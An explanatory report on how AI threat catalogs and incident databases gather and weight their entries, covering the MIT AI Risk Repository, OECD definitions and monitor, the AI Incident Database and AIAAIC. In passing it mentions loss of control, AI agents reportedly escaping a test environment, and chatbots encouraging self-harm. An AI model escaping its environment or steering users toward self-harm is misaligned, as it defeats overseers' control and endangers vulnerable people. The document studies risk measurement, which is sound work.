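# Where AI threat catalogs get their entries and what their sources leave out

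## What a threat catalog is and how it can be lopsided

A threat catalog is an organised list of ways a technology could cause harm or has caused it. Safety engineers have kept such lists for decades. In failure mode and effects analysis, for example, they list each function of a machine and the ways that function can fail. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) found that catalogs for artificial intelligence (AI) are newer, mostly from after 2020. They are also less orderly, because the same general-purpose model can be used in a hospital and by a fraud ring. A single AI catalog may include a chatbot that leaks medical records, a cloned voice in a ransom call, a hiring model that gives older applicants lower scores and a system that its operators can no longer control.

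The narrower term "taxonomy" refers to the system of categories into which a catalog's entries are sorted. A catalog can work with a loose taxonomy. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a long list for general-purpose AI, uses overlapping categories only as a search aid and lets readers choose whatever taxonomy suits them.

One widely used catalog is itself made of catalogs. The AI Risk Repository, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), pools more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*. Its taxonomy has seven domains, with 24 subdomains below them:

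1. **Discrimination and toxicity:** unfair treatment of groups, worse performance for some groups, and exposure to harmful content.
2. **Privacy and security:** leaks or inferences of sensitive information, and attacks on AI systems themselves.
3. **Misinformation:** false output that misleads people without anyone intending it, and the loss of a shared picture of reality.
4. **Malicious actors and misuse:** disinformation and surveillance at scale, fraud, cyberattacks and weapons.
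5. **Human-computer interaction:** over-reliance on AI, emotional dependence, and loss of human agency.
6. **Socioeconomic and environmental harms:** concentrated power, inequality and worse jobs, the devaluing of human work, racing between developers, failures of governance, and environmental damage.
7. **AI system safety, failures and limitations:** AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, dangerous capabilities, unreliability, opacity, risks from many AI systems interacting, and the welfare of AI systems that might be sentient.

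Some entries describe damage, such as a leaked record, and others describe conditions that make damage more likely, such as a model nobody can interpret. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their database doesn't separate the two. This matters when counting entries, because one chain of events can account for several.

### Harm, risk, hazard and incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has tried to settle the vocabulary. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, start from the difference between actual and potential harm. In their definition an **AI incident** is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

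- injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The definition of an incident is broader than it looks. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and financial loss counts as harm to property. A developer can also cause an incident before release, by training a model on material in breach of copyright.

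An **AI hazard** is defined the same way, except that the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead to" an incident, so the OECD counts near misses as hazards. For more severe harm, Perset and Aranda add the serious incident, such as one involving a death or an irreversible disruption of infrastructure, and the AI disaster, which disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

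Databases differ in what they count as an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public record that Slattery and colleagues cite, includes cases in which a system *nearly* caused harm. The safest general reading of "incident" is therefore a recorded event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm.

**Risk** is the possibility of a harm, together with its likelihood and severity. It is clearer to use **harm** only for damage that has occurred, whether to people, property, institutions or the environment, though Perset and Aranda sometimes use it for the possibility as well. For example, a scammer emptying someone's bank account with a cloned voice is a harm, and the chance that scammers will empty many more accounts this way next year is a risk.

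### Who uses a catalog, and what becomes of a missing threat

Regulators write catalogs into law. The European Union's AI Act lists high-risk applications and requires risk management and technical documentation for high-risk systems. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, point out that the Act also includes a mechanism for amending the list. This suggests that the drafters expected the list to go out of date.

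The Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does something similar for the most advanced models. The Code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following it complies with the Act. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the Code requires developers always to assess four "specified" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also identify other systemic risks for themselves, working from broad types such as public health, public security and fundamental rights (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). A company therefore has to assess the four named risks even if no one there worries about them, but someone has to think of any other risk before the company can assess it.

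Test designers also take their categories from catalogs. MLCommons, an industry consortium, tests the safety of chat systems with more than 24,000 prompts per language across twelve hazard categories. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that safety benchmarks are emerging for particular systemic risks, including the Code's four. So a short list written for one legal purpose can shape what engineers measure.

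Listing a hazard doesn't guarantee that it is tested for, though. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* describes an early version of the benchmark, from 2024, that had 13 hazard categories in its taxonomy but tests for only seven. A reader who looked only at the taxonomy would have thought the benchmark covered six more categories than it did.

A catalog helps auditors set the scope of an audit. Slattery and colleagues ask who decides which risks belong in an audit, and observe that some companies' risk frameworks cover only a narrow set. They also argue that, without an agreed list, developers are more likely to publish incomplete safety plans. That is plausible, but they support it with a few examples and no measurement. Companies that sell governance tools also build on catalogs. Credo AI, one such company, told the MIT AI Risk Initiative that the repository was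 a starting point for its own risk taxonomy, which now sits alongside more than 100 regulations and 100 controls.

Finally, researchers use catalogs to measure which risks other documents cover. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) sorted over 1,000 governance documents by the risks each one covers. This method can reveal a threat that the taxonomy lists but the documents neglect. It will struggle to reveal a threat missing from both, because the results have no empty row for it.

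### Where the entries come from

Five kinds of source supply most of the material.

- **News and incident databases** record events that somebody noticed and published; the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* concedes that its own news-fed collection probably holds only a subset of what happens.
- **Expert literature and panels** gather what specialists have argued, observed or expect.
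- **Red-teaming and company reports** describe failures that people or programs provoked on purpose, and misuse that a company caught on its own service.
- **Users' accounts** are first-hand descriptions, in complaints, interviews or forum posts, of what an AI system did to someone.
- **Fiction and invented scenarios** describe events that nobody has yet seen.

A careful catalog-maker mixes sources. According to CSET, the European Code has developers write scenarios for each risk and then collect evidence from scientific literature, incident databases, red-teaming, and interviews with experts and laypeople.

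### Missing coverage and wrong weight

A catalog can be lopsided in two ways, and people who complain about one often cite evidence of the other.

**Coverage** is whether a catalog contains a kind of threat at all. **Weight** is the share of its entries, or of its users' attention, that a kind of threat receives. For example, the MIT repository covers the welfare of AI systems in its own subdomain, but the topic has little weight there. When Slattery and colleagues counted 1,612 risks from 65 documents, that subdomain held under 1% of the risks and appeared in 3% of the documents.

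A threat's weight in a catalog depends on how it is measured. In the same count, exposure to toxic content made up 8% of the risks and unfair discrimination 6%, but 63% of the documents mentioned unfair discrimination and only 33% mentioned toxic content. A few documents had split toxic content into many narrow entries, and splitting an entry increases a threat's share of the list even when the threat itself hasn't changed.

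Slattery and colleagues say that their database "does not convey the impact or likelihood of risks", but they also describe several areas as underexplored relative to their importance. They may well be right, but a count of entries shows only how much has been written about an area, so its importance has to be judged on other grounds.

The two faults also need different fixes. Checking for gaps in coverage means searching places that the catalog's makers didn't. A catalog with no gaps can still give harms the wrong weight, and correcting that takes evidence about how often each harm occurs and how bad it is.

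### Vivid and mundane

The usual complaint about weight is that catalogs favour the vivid over the mundane. A **vivid threat** is concrete, dramatic and easy to picture, usually a sudden event with a clear culprit or victim. A **mundane threat** is ordinary, gradual or spread thinly over many people, whatever its total cost. Both words bundle together properties that can vary separately. Perset and Aranda list several of them as dimensions of harm, including whether it is one-off or cumulative, whether it falls directly on individuals or indirectly on a group, and how severe it is. For judging catalogs, three contrasts do most of the work:

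| Threat | Sudden or gradual | Attributable or diffuse | Rare and severe, or frequent and small |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack that blacks out a city | Sudden | Attributable, if investigators succeed | Rare and severe |
| Voice-cloning fraud against one family | Sudden | Attributable | Frequent and small |
| Hiring model that slightly disfavours one group | Gradual | Diffuse | Frequent and small |
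| Power collecting in a few AI companies | Gradual | Partly attributable | Rare and severe |
| Loss of skills through reliance on AI | Gradual | Diffuse | Frequent and small |

The blackout is vivid and the loss of skills mundane in every column. The voice-cloning fraud makes a good news story, but each case is small. The concentration of power could be among the worst things on the list, but it doesn't happen on a single day.

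A source can favour one property of threats without favouring the others. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 public incident reports from two databases, both of which define an incident as a single event. Harms that build up over months or years, such as a decline in critical thinking, are therefore unlikely to appear in them, and this would be true even if journalists had no preference for dramatic stories. Li and colleagues also suspect that sensational topics, such as deepfake impersonation, get too many reports. Deepfake frauds are often frequent and small, so a database could overcount them and still contain hardly any rare, severe events.

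"Vivid" and "mundane" don't describe how real or how large a threat is. A mundane threat may be enormous, and the OECD definition includes a "series of events" partly because small incidents can accumulate into a serious one.

### Overweighted compared with what?

A threat is overweighted if its weight in the catalog is too large relative to a **baseline**, which might be the number of events, the number of people affected, the money lost or the expected future harm. The same threat can be overweighted relative to one baseline and underweighted relative to another.

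In an invented year, AI causes 10,000 frauds of $1,000 each and one outage that costs $90 million. The frauds are nearly all of the events, but their combined cost of $10 million is a tenth of the losses. Assuming that each fraud has one victim and the outage cuts off 500,000 people gives another baseline. Assuming that the frauds recur every year and such an outage happens about once a decade gives one more.

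| Baseline | Share for the frauds | Share for the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Number of events | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| People affected | 2% | 98% |
| Money lost that year | 10% | 90% |
| Expected loss per future year | 53% | 47% |

Now suppose a catalog gives each threat one entry, so that each has half the weight. By number of events the catalog grossly overweights the outage. By money lost that year it underweights the outage. By expected loss it is about right. Nobody in this dispute has made an arithmetical mistake, and they could argue for a long time before noticing that they were using different denominators. (Money is an imperfect measure too. A loss of $1,000 may ruin one victim and barely register with another.)

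Expected future harm is usually the baseline people care about when they decide what to prepare for. It is also the hardest to measure, and the record of past events is nearly useless for catastrophes that have never happened. Suppose an AI disaster costing $1 trillion has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, a hundred times the cost of the frauds. If the yearly chance is instead one in a million, the expected loss is $1 million, a tenth of the cost of the frauds. In either case, a ten-year record has at least a 99% chance of containing no such disaster, so an incident database can't show whether the disaster deserves far more weight than fraud or far less.

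Ten years without a disaster are evidence against a high yearly chance of one. If the yearly chance had been 26% or higher, the probability of ten such years would have been less than 5%. But that calculation assumes a constant chance from year to year, which is hard to defend for a technology whose abilities change so quickly. Narrowing the range further takes other kinds of evidence, such as tests of what models can do, near misses and arguments about how a disaster would unfold.

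Li and colleagues separate "existing" risks, which people have already seen cause harm, from existential ones, which would destroy humanity or permanently cripple its prospects. They argue for attention to existing risks because those harms are here, are likely to persist and can accumulate, and they grant that some work on existential risk is essential. Their argument doesn't depend on catastrophe being improbable, and 499 incident reports couldn't have shown that it is. The lack of any recorded existential catastrophe is also no reason to give such catastrophes more entries in a catalog than they already have.

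## How news reports become AI incident records

Most AI incident records begin as news articles. The people who run the public databases work from what journalists, courts and researchers have already published, rather than investigating incidents themselves. They decide which stories describe an AI incident and which stories cover the same incident. Researchers draw repeatedly on three databases, which handle these decisions differently.

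### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database depends on people who send in things they have read. It had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 84% came from 123 named contributors and the rest from an unknown number of anonymous ones. The submissions are mostly news articles, with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. Most contributors pass on articles they happen to come across, although some set up keyword alerts or use machine translation to cover other languages.

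Human editors then classify each submission. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, explain that editors can record an incident on the basis of an allegation, without waiting for a court or a crash investigator. Many incident titles contain "reportedly" or "purportedly". Near harms, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, also count as incidents. Harms that haven't happened yet go into a separate collection of "issues".

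A new story gets an incident number, and later articles about the same incident go under that number. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) gives the latest number as 1618 at the end of July 2026, roughly double the about 750 incidents available to Paeth and colleagues in 2024.

A single incident number can cover very different amounts of harm. Incident 1585 covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake, while Incidents 1567 and 1568 each cover one delivery robot that crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago, two days apart. Some cases have no clear boundaries. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Paeth and colleagues use as an example, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the algorithm entered the process, and the harm to families whose children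 went into foster care has no obvious end date. An editor could defensibly record this as one incident or as one for each family.

The database's contents also depend on what its editors search for. Reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo led Atherton, who edits the database, to search the local press and then work backwards through older stories. As a result, about 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harms occur. They are better evidence of how much the database was missing before the search. In the previous quarter, Atherton had run similar searches of Balkan news and fact-checking services and found deepfake scams from 2023 and 2024 that the database had missed. Thorough searches of the press in many other countries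 would presumably find similar gaps.

### The OECD monitor

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor has no volunteers reading the paper. Software does nearly all of the work, and the OECD describes the process it has used since November 2024 in steps:

1. **Gathering.** Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles on the same happening into an "event". The monitor retrieves the events that carry AI-related tags, such as "facial recognition" or "self-driving car".
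2. **Sorting events.** A small language model reads each event's summary and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. **Checking articles.** The models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label among them. If two out of three articles look like hazards, an event that started as an incident becomes a hazard.
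4. **Describing.** Another model writes the title, the summary and details such as the country and type of harm. It works from three articles in different outlets, which the software chooses by each outlet's rank in its own country.
5. **Merging.** The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, it becomes a new entry.

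The models process about 1,000 AI-related events each day. The OECD gives two figures for how many become entries, around 10 a day and an average of 30 a day, so the models discard at least 97% of the events.

The monitor is much bigger than the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in it in spring 2026. By mid-September its public page, OECD's *AIM* (2025), listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards combined.

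Of the sixteen entries at the top of that page in mid-September, eight were hazards, and four of those reported only what people had said about AI's risks. A bank's chief executive warned of job cuts, a central banker warned about AI in finance, experts at a Beijing forum called for talks on military AI, and two investors or technologists argued over whether AI could crash the price of Bitcoin. The labelling model's stated reason each time was that the harm under discussion could plausibly happen. That is defensible, but it puts speeches about a danger in the same category as near misses, and anyone who quotes the monitor's total as a number of "AI incidents" is counting both.

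Older entries have a further problem. Before November 2024 the monitor used an earlier kind of classifier. OECD's *Event Registry data* reports that 89% of the sentences it flagged in testing really described an AI incident, and that it caught 90% of those that did. It was much worse at saying what type of harm had occurred, scoring only 57%. The OECD is relabelling the old entries with the new method, but until it finishes, an apparent shift in types of harm around 2024 could be partly a change of software. (The 90% also refers only to sentences in news articles. A harm that no journalist wrote about can't lower the score.)

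### AIAAIC

The third database, AIAAIC, is short for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". Its name is broader than the other two because a controversy needn't involve a demonstrated harm. Paeth and colleagues describe it as an index of similar public reports that uses different methods. Researchers have taken from it the case of a high school near Baltimore where an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun and armed police handcuffed the student.

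AIAAIC generally dates its records by year, whereas the OECD monitor gives a full date. This makes the databases harder to merge, because a year alone isn't enough to tell whether two records of "a chatbot harmed a teenager, 2024" describe one case or two.

### Split events and composite stories

News about a single incident can arrive over years, starting with a first report and perhaps followed by a lawsuit, an official finding and a long magazine article. The OECD monitor adds articles to an entry for only four days after the event first appears, and the OECD says later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. The merging step should catch some of these, but Mengesha and colleagues think the window probably still has a real effect on the counts. The window also favours some kinds of incident, because a death that leads to a trial has more chances to become a new entry than a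 small fraud that appears once in a local paper.

The opposite problem is the composite story, in which one entry covers many events or no particular event. A trend piece about deepfake scams, for example, may mention a dozen victims. Software can also combine barely related stories. One OECD entry from September 2026 combines OpenAI agents escaping from a test environment with a copyright lawsuit over news articles. Two other entries, dated a day apart, look very much like one announcement entered twice. Both describe misuse that Anthropic had disclosed, including misuse by a group in Yemen.

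Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases where a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an apparent rise of nearly tenfold. After they removed duplicates and composite stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Human editing didn't solve the problem either. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, only six were about individual people, while three reported safety tests and three were composites. A language model estimated that the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of that estimate came from two composites, one of which concerned an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. The total for 2025 is therefore 12, 6 or more than 10,000, depending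 on whether one counts entries, individual cases or estimated instances.

### Six filters between a harm and a record

Duplicates inflate the databases, but omissions are the larger problem. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that a harm must pass to enter a public database. The table follows two harms through these filters. The second is based on their example of a harm unlikely to get in, with some details added here.

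| Filter | What has to happen | A robotaxi kills a pedestrian | A credit model marks down certain postcodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | Witnesses see it | Each applicant sees only a refusal |
| Attribution | Someone recognises that AI was involved | The car has no driver | The refusal letter doesn't mention a model |
| Recording | A record comes into being and survives | Police and a regulator write reports | The lender replaces the model and deletes its logs |
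| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | Reporters ask for the files | The lender has every reason to keep quiet |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | Dozens of outlets cover the crash in English | One local paper covers it in another language |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | It is clearly an incident | There is no date and no named victim |

An incident must pass all six filters to enter the database, so differences in the probability of passing each one compound. In an invented example, one kind of harm has a probability of 0.8 of passing each filter, given that it passed the earlier ones, and another has a probability of 0.4. Their chances of reaching the database are 0.8⁶, or about 26%, and 0.4⁶, or about 0.4%. If each harm happens 10,000 times, the database will contain about 2,600 records of the first and 41 of the second, a ratio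 of about 64 to 1, even though the first was only twice as likely to pass any given filter.

Uneven filters can exclude just as many harms. If a harm has a 95% chance of passing each of five filters but only a 1% chance of being attributed to AI, its chance of entering the database is less than 0.8%. Doctors, lawyers and victims may all document it thoroughly without anyone realising that an AI system was involved.

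This also limits what better databases can achieve on their own. Editors control capture and scope. If they doubled the second harm's chance of capture from 0.4 to 0.8, its overall chance of being recorded would rise from 0.4% to 0.8%. That would be a useful improvement, and roughly the kind that Atherton's searches in the Balkans aim for, but over 99% of the cases would still be missing.

The real probabilities are unknown and surely vary by country. They also aren't independent, because a single lawsuit can help get a harm attributed, recorded and disclosed. Multiplying them still works if each figure is the chance that a harm passes a filter after passing all the earlier ones. It would be a mistake to estimate each of the six figures across all harms and then multiply them.

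Mengesha and colleagues expect the filters to favour harms that are acute, dramatic, novel and obviously caused by AI, especially when the victims are well-off, vocal speakers of English. They expect slow, subtle and diffuse harms to be recorded less often, along with harms to marginalised people and harms in places with little regulation. This is close to the distinction between vivid and mundane threats, except that whether a harm gets recorded can also depend on the victim's language and wealth.

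### What journalists choose to cover

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) partly tests the common suspicion that databases built from news reports neglect slow harms because journalists do. The researchers collected English-language articles about AI that outlets in six countries published online between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model picked out the articles that mentioned a negative impact of AI, summarised each impact and sorted it into one of the seven domains of the MIT taxonomy. This produced 36,793 impacts from 12,385 articles. On a sample of 300 impacts that the researchers had labelled by hand, the model's overall accuracy score was 0.90 out of 1, but only 0.76 for human-computer interaction.

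The table gives the share of each country's articles that mentioned four of the domains. One article could mention several.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious actors and misuse | Discrimination and toxicity | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
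| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

A catalog-maker reading South African news would come away with noticeably different priorities from one reading Israeli news. Human-computer interaction, which includes over-reliance on AI and the loss of human agency, was the least covered domain in every country, with about 9% of articles overall. The domain that covers both AI escaping human control and ordinary unreliability made up only about 20% of articles in the United States and 21% in Israel, where it was most common.

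Coverage also varied with political leaning. Among American articles, 25.7% of those from right-leaning outlets mentioned socioeconomic and environmental risks, compared with 36.7% of those from left-leaning outlets. Right-of-centre outlets had the highest share, at 40.2%, so the share did not fall steadily from left to right. Right-leaning outlets mentioned discrimination and toxicity more often than left-leaning ones (36.1% to 24.9%), but they often meant something different by it, a difference that doesn't show up in category counts. Their examples included chatbots skewed against conservatives, while left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that disadvantage applicants of colour.

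More than 80% of the articles the researchers selected were inaccessible because of paywalls, missing pages or sign-up forms. All of the articles were in English, which is a serious limit for India and South Africa, and the right-leaning group contained only about 460 articles. The researchers also gave a passing mention of a risk the same weight as a long investigation. The exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight, but the large differences between countries are probably real.

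These results suggest that journalists do cover diffuse harms. The socioeconomic domain, which includes inequality, worse jobs and environmental damage, was the most common in both the American and the South African articles. But an article about AI and inequality may not describe a dated event, a particular AI system or an identifiable victim, so it doesn't fit in a database of single events. A good part of the loss of diffuse harms from these records therefore seems to happen when databases apply their scope rules, rather than when journalists choose what to cover. The OECD monitor can still record diffuse threats as hazards, and a speech about them by a prominent person is one of the easier ways for them to qualify.

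Media attention also shifts over time. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 thematic clusters, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each cluster's share of coverage. Some shares rose, some fell, and others came and went. A cluster's share can fall even when its number of reports grows. If health reports went from 100 out of 1,000 to 150 out of 2,000, their number would rise by 50%, but their share would drop from 10% to 7.5%.

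TIME found a similar shift in the AI Incident Database. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of incidents involving people's relationships with chatbots rose. The drop in discrimination reports is weak evidence that AI systems became fairer, because novel harms are more likely to be reported and recorded, and a tenth story about a biased algorithm is less novel than the first about a chatbot and a delusion. As a harm becomes more common, it may be recorded less often even while the total damage grows.

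### Slow harms and the children's record

Harms to children are a useful test because many of the worst fears about them concern slow processes, such as growing dependence on a companion chatbot. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI had harmed someone under 18 or created a credible risk of doing so. The OECD monitor supplied 1,143 of them (86%), AIAAIC 141 and the AI Incident Database 47. The study therefore largely reflects how the monitor records incidents, including its tendency to split one event into several entries. The researchers excluded duplicates but caution that related events may still appear separately.

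Each incident was labelled with the harm to the child and, separately, any wider harm to society. The most common harms to the child were to dignity and identity (475 cases), followed by psychological harm (409). Sexualised depictions and sexual exploitation together made up 447 cases, a third of the collection. Compulsive use accounted for 79.

Jiao and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking of what AI does to children. Dependence, subtle persuasion and long-running emotional problems build up in private, they argue, and rarely produce a discrete event that anyone could report. A fake nude image circulating around a school, by contrast, involves a picture, a victim, often a culprit and sometimes a police investigation. So the ratio of 447 to 79 partly reflects how easy each kind of harm is to report. The study can't be used to measure how large that effect is, because every case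 in it had already been through the filters. Measuring it would require a source that doesn't start with publicity, such as a survey of children, whose own accounts of what happened are missing from the collection.

In one of the researchers' worked examples, a fourteen-year-old boy formed a close attachment to a chatbot persona over several months and then died by suicide. The researchers classified cases by outcome, so they recorded the harm as loss of life and noted the attachment as part of how it came about. Without the death, the case would probably not have been recorded. A teenager who formed the same attachment, lost sleep and friends, and eventually drifted away from the app would not appear in any of the three databases unless a parent sued or a journalist reported the case. Harms that develop slowly are therefore most likely to be recorded when they are most extreme, which makes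 them look rarer and deadlier than they are.

### What news-based records are good for

Journalists have a large advantage over most other sources because they don't work for the companies whose products they write about. Allaham and colleagues point out that reporters can uncover effects that conflict with a company's interests, and cite investigations of the Dutch benefits scandal and of COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts have used to predict reoffending. Neither story was likely to appear first in a developer's own safety report.

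Incident records are better evidence of which kinds of harm occur than of how common they are. A single well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of harm belongs in a catalog, even if the database badly misrepresents its frequency. Records can therefore improve a catalog's categories. Jiao and colleagues started with categories from earlier, adult-oriented taxonomies. When some cases in a first batch of incidents didn't fit, they added more specific types, including sexual exploitation, compulsive use and over-reliance. The finished taxonomy therefore reflects both the incidents and the categories the researchers started with.

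Mengesha and colleagues suggest treating the number of recorded cases as a minimum estimate of frequency. They argue that under-reporting is so severe that even a database with some duplicates will usually contain fewer cases than really occurred. That seems right for common harms such as fraud, but less reliable for rare ones, where a few false allegations or repeated entries could outnumber the real events. Composite entries also have to be removed before counting. Even a sound minimum doesn't help much in comparing two threats. If a database shows at least 400 cases of one harm and at least 40 of another, the second could still be more common.

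In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) accept that media coverage filters what enters the AI Incident Database, and ask what researchers can still learn from it. They study patterns of responsibility after an AI harm, such as how developers, deployers and lawmakers respond. Press coverage suits that question better than questions about frequency, because apologies, lawsuits and new rules are mostly public acts that journalists record well. Coverage still affects which responses can be studied, since a company whose failure never reaches the press may never have to respond to it. But the database is a reasonable source for studying how institutions behave once a harm has become public.

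## How literature reviews and expert panels list AI risks

Experts can write about a risk before it has harmed anyone. They reason from how a technology works, from experiments and from experience in other fields, so their lists can include harms that newspapers haven't reported, such as an AI-assisted pandemic or a slow decline in human judgement. Literature reviews collect what experts have already written, and panels ask experts directly. The MIT AI Risk Repository is a review, and in 2025 a panel of 272 experts rated the risks in its taxonomy.

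### Making the MIT repository

Slattery and colleagues began in April 2024 by searching the academic database Scopus and seven servers where researchers post papers before peer review. They looked for English-language documents that mentioned AI along with a word such as "risk" or "harm" and a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy". They also followed citations and asked experts for suggestions. This gave them 17,288 documents, too many to read.

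Two reviewers therefore used software that learns from their decisions and moves the most promising titles and abstracts to the front of the queue. They screened 7,945 documents before stopping, and one of their conditions for stopping was a run of 50 irrelevant ones. The first ranking model placed one of four papers that the team already considered essential several thousand places down the queue, whereas a second model put it in the first two. Checking where known papers ranked was useful, but it can't show how many relevant papers remained among the 9,343 documents that nobody screened.

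The team read 91 documents in full and kept 43. It found 21 of these through the keyword search, 13 by following citations and nine through experts. Since then it has relied on recommendations, accepting 31 of the 122 documents that people proposed. So 40 of the 74 frameworks in the March 2026 version are there because someone recommended them. This is a sensible way to keep up with a fast-moving field, but it favours frameworks known to people in touch with the team.

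The researchers then copied out each framework's categories and subcategories, keeping the original wording where they could. The March 2026 version has 1,725 of these entries. To sort them, the team used a method called best-fit framework synthesis:

1. **Choose an existing taxonomy.** The team chose *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, which Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, because it was comprehensive and among the most cited.
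2. **Sort the entries into its categories.** Each entry goes into the single category that fits it best.
3. **Look for themes among the misfits.** The most common misfits concerned failures and limitations of AI systems, attacks on those systems, and competition between developers or failures of governance.
4. **Amend the categories and repeat.** The team stopped when every relevant entry had a place.

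The team classified 1,506 entries (87%). The rest had too little detail or didn't describe a risk. A single researcher sorted each entry, consulting the team when necessary, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would sort them the same way.

The team used the same method to build a second taxonomy, which classifies risks by cause. About as many entries describe risks caused by AI systems (42%) as by human decisions (38%). Far more describe risks that arise after an AI system's release (62%) than before it (13%).

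### How much a single framework covers

In the 2025 version of the repository, Slattery and colleagues found that the average framework mentioned 8 of the 24 subdomains. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a 2024 report by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, mentioned the most, with 19.

| Most covered subdomains | Share of frameworks | Least covered subdomains | Share of frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
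| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | AI welfare and rights | 3% |
| Loss of privacy | 59% | Risks from many AI systems interacting | 5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | Loss of a shared picture of reality | 16% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | Unequal performance across groups | 17% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 51% | Competition between developers or states | 21% |

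The 2026 version hardly changed this. Frameworks still cover eight subdomains on average, and the range now runs from one to 20. AI welfare still appears in 3% of documents, or two, and risks from interacting AI systems have risen to 7%. The average was about the same in the first version, from 2024. MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, reported then that frameworks mentioned an average of 34% of the 23 subdomains listed at the time, or about eight.

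Coverage of individual subdomains has changed more. Competition between developers or states appeared in 12% of frameworks in the first version and 21% in 2025, so a low figure can partly mean that a concern is new.

Low coverage isn't necessarily a fault, either. Thirteen of the 74 documents deal only with large language models, and four only with artificial general intelligence, so their writers didn't set out to cover everything. The score is also relative, because the 24 subdomains come from the frameworks themselves and each framework is measured against what the others mention. If all of them missed ten kinds of risk, the true average coverage would be 8 out of 34, and readers couldn't tell that from the repository.

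### Lists made from other lists

When researchers build a list from earlier lists, a risk can seem more important just because it is repeated. Of the 65 documents in the 2025 version, 27 were themselves reviews of existing literature, and 25 didn't explain their method in any detail. Reviewers can copy a risk from one list to the next without adding evidence for it. Three of the 65 are successive taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues from 2021, 2022 and 2023, so a risk that appears in all three gets three entries. Anyone counting entries could mistake this for agreement among three independent groups.

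Some frameworks also divide risks much more finely than others. As a result, toxic content has more entries than unfair discrimination, even though it appears in far fewer documents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version had about 770 entries from 43 frameworks, or 18 each. In April 2025 the team added nine frameworks with about 600 entries, or 67 each. Those nine were a seventh of the frameworks at the time but supplied more than a third of the entries. Counting frameworks instead of entries corrects for this, but it still counts Weidinger and colleagues three times.

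A list built this way also takes its categories from the taxonomy it starts with. The six areas of Weidinger's taxonomy became the repository's first six domains, with modest changes. Many of the risks that didn't fit went into a new seventh domain, which by 2025 held 26% of the entries, more than any other. That is why an AI system pursuing its own goals shares a domain with ordinary unreliability. If the team had started from a taxonomy of catastrophic risks, loss of control might well have had several domains of its own, and hate speech might have been a subdomain of something else.

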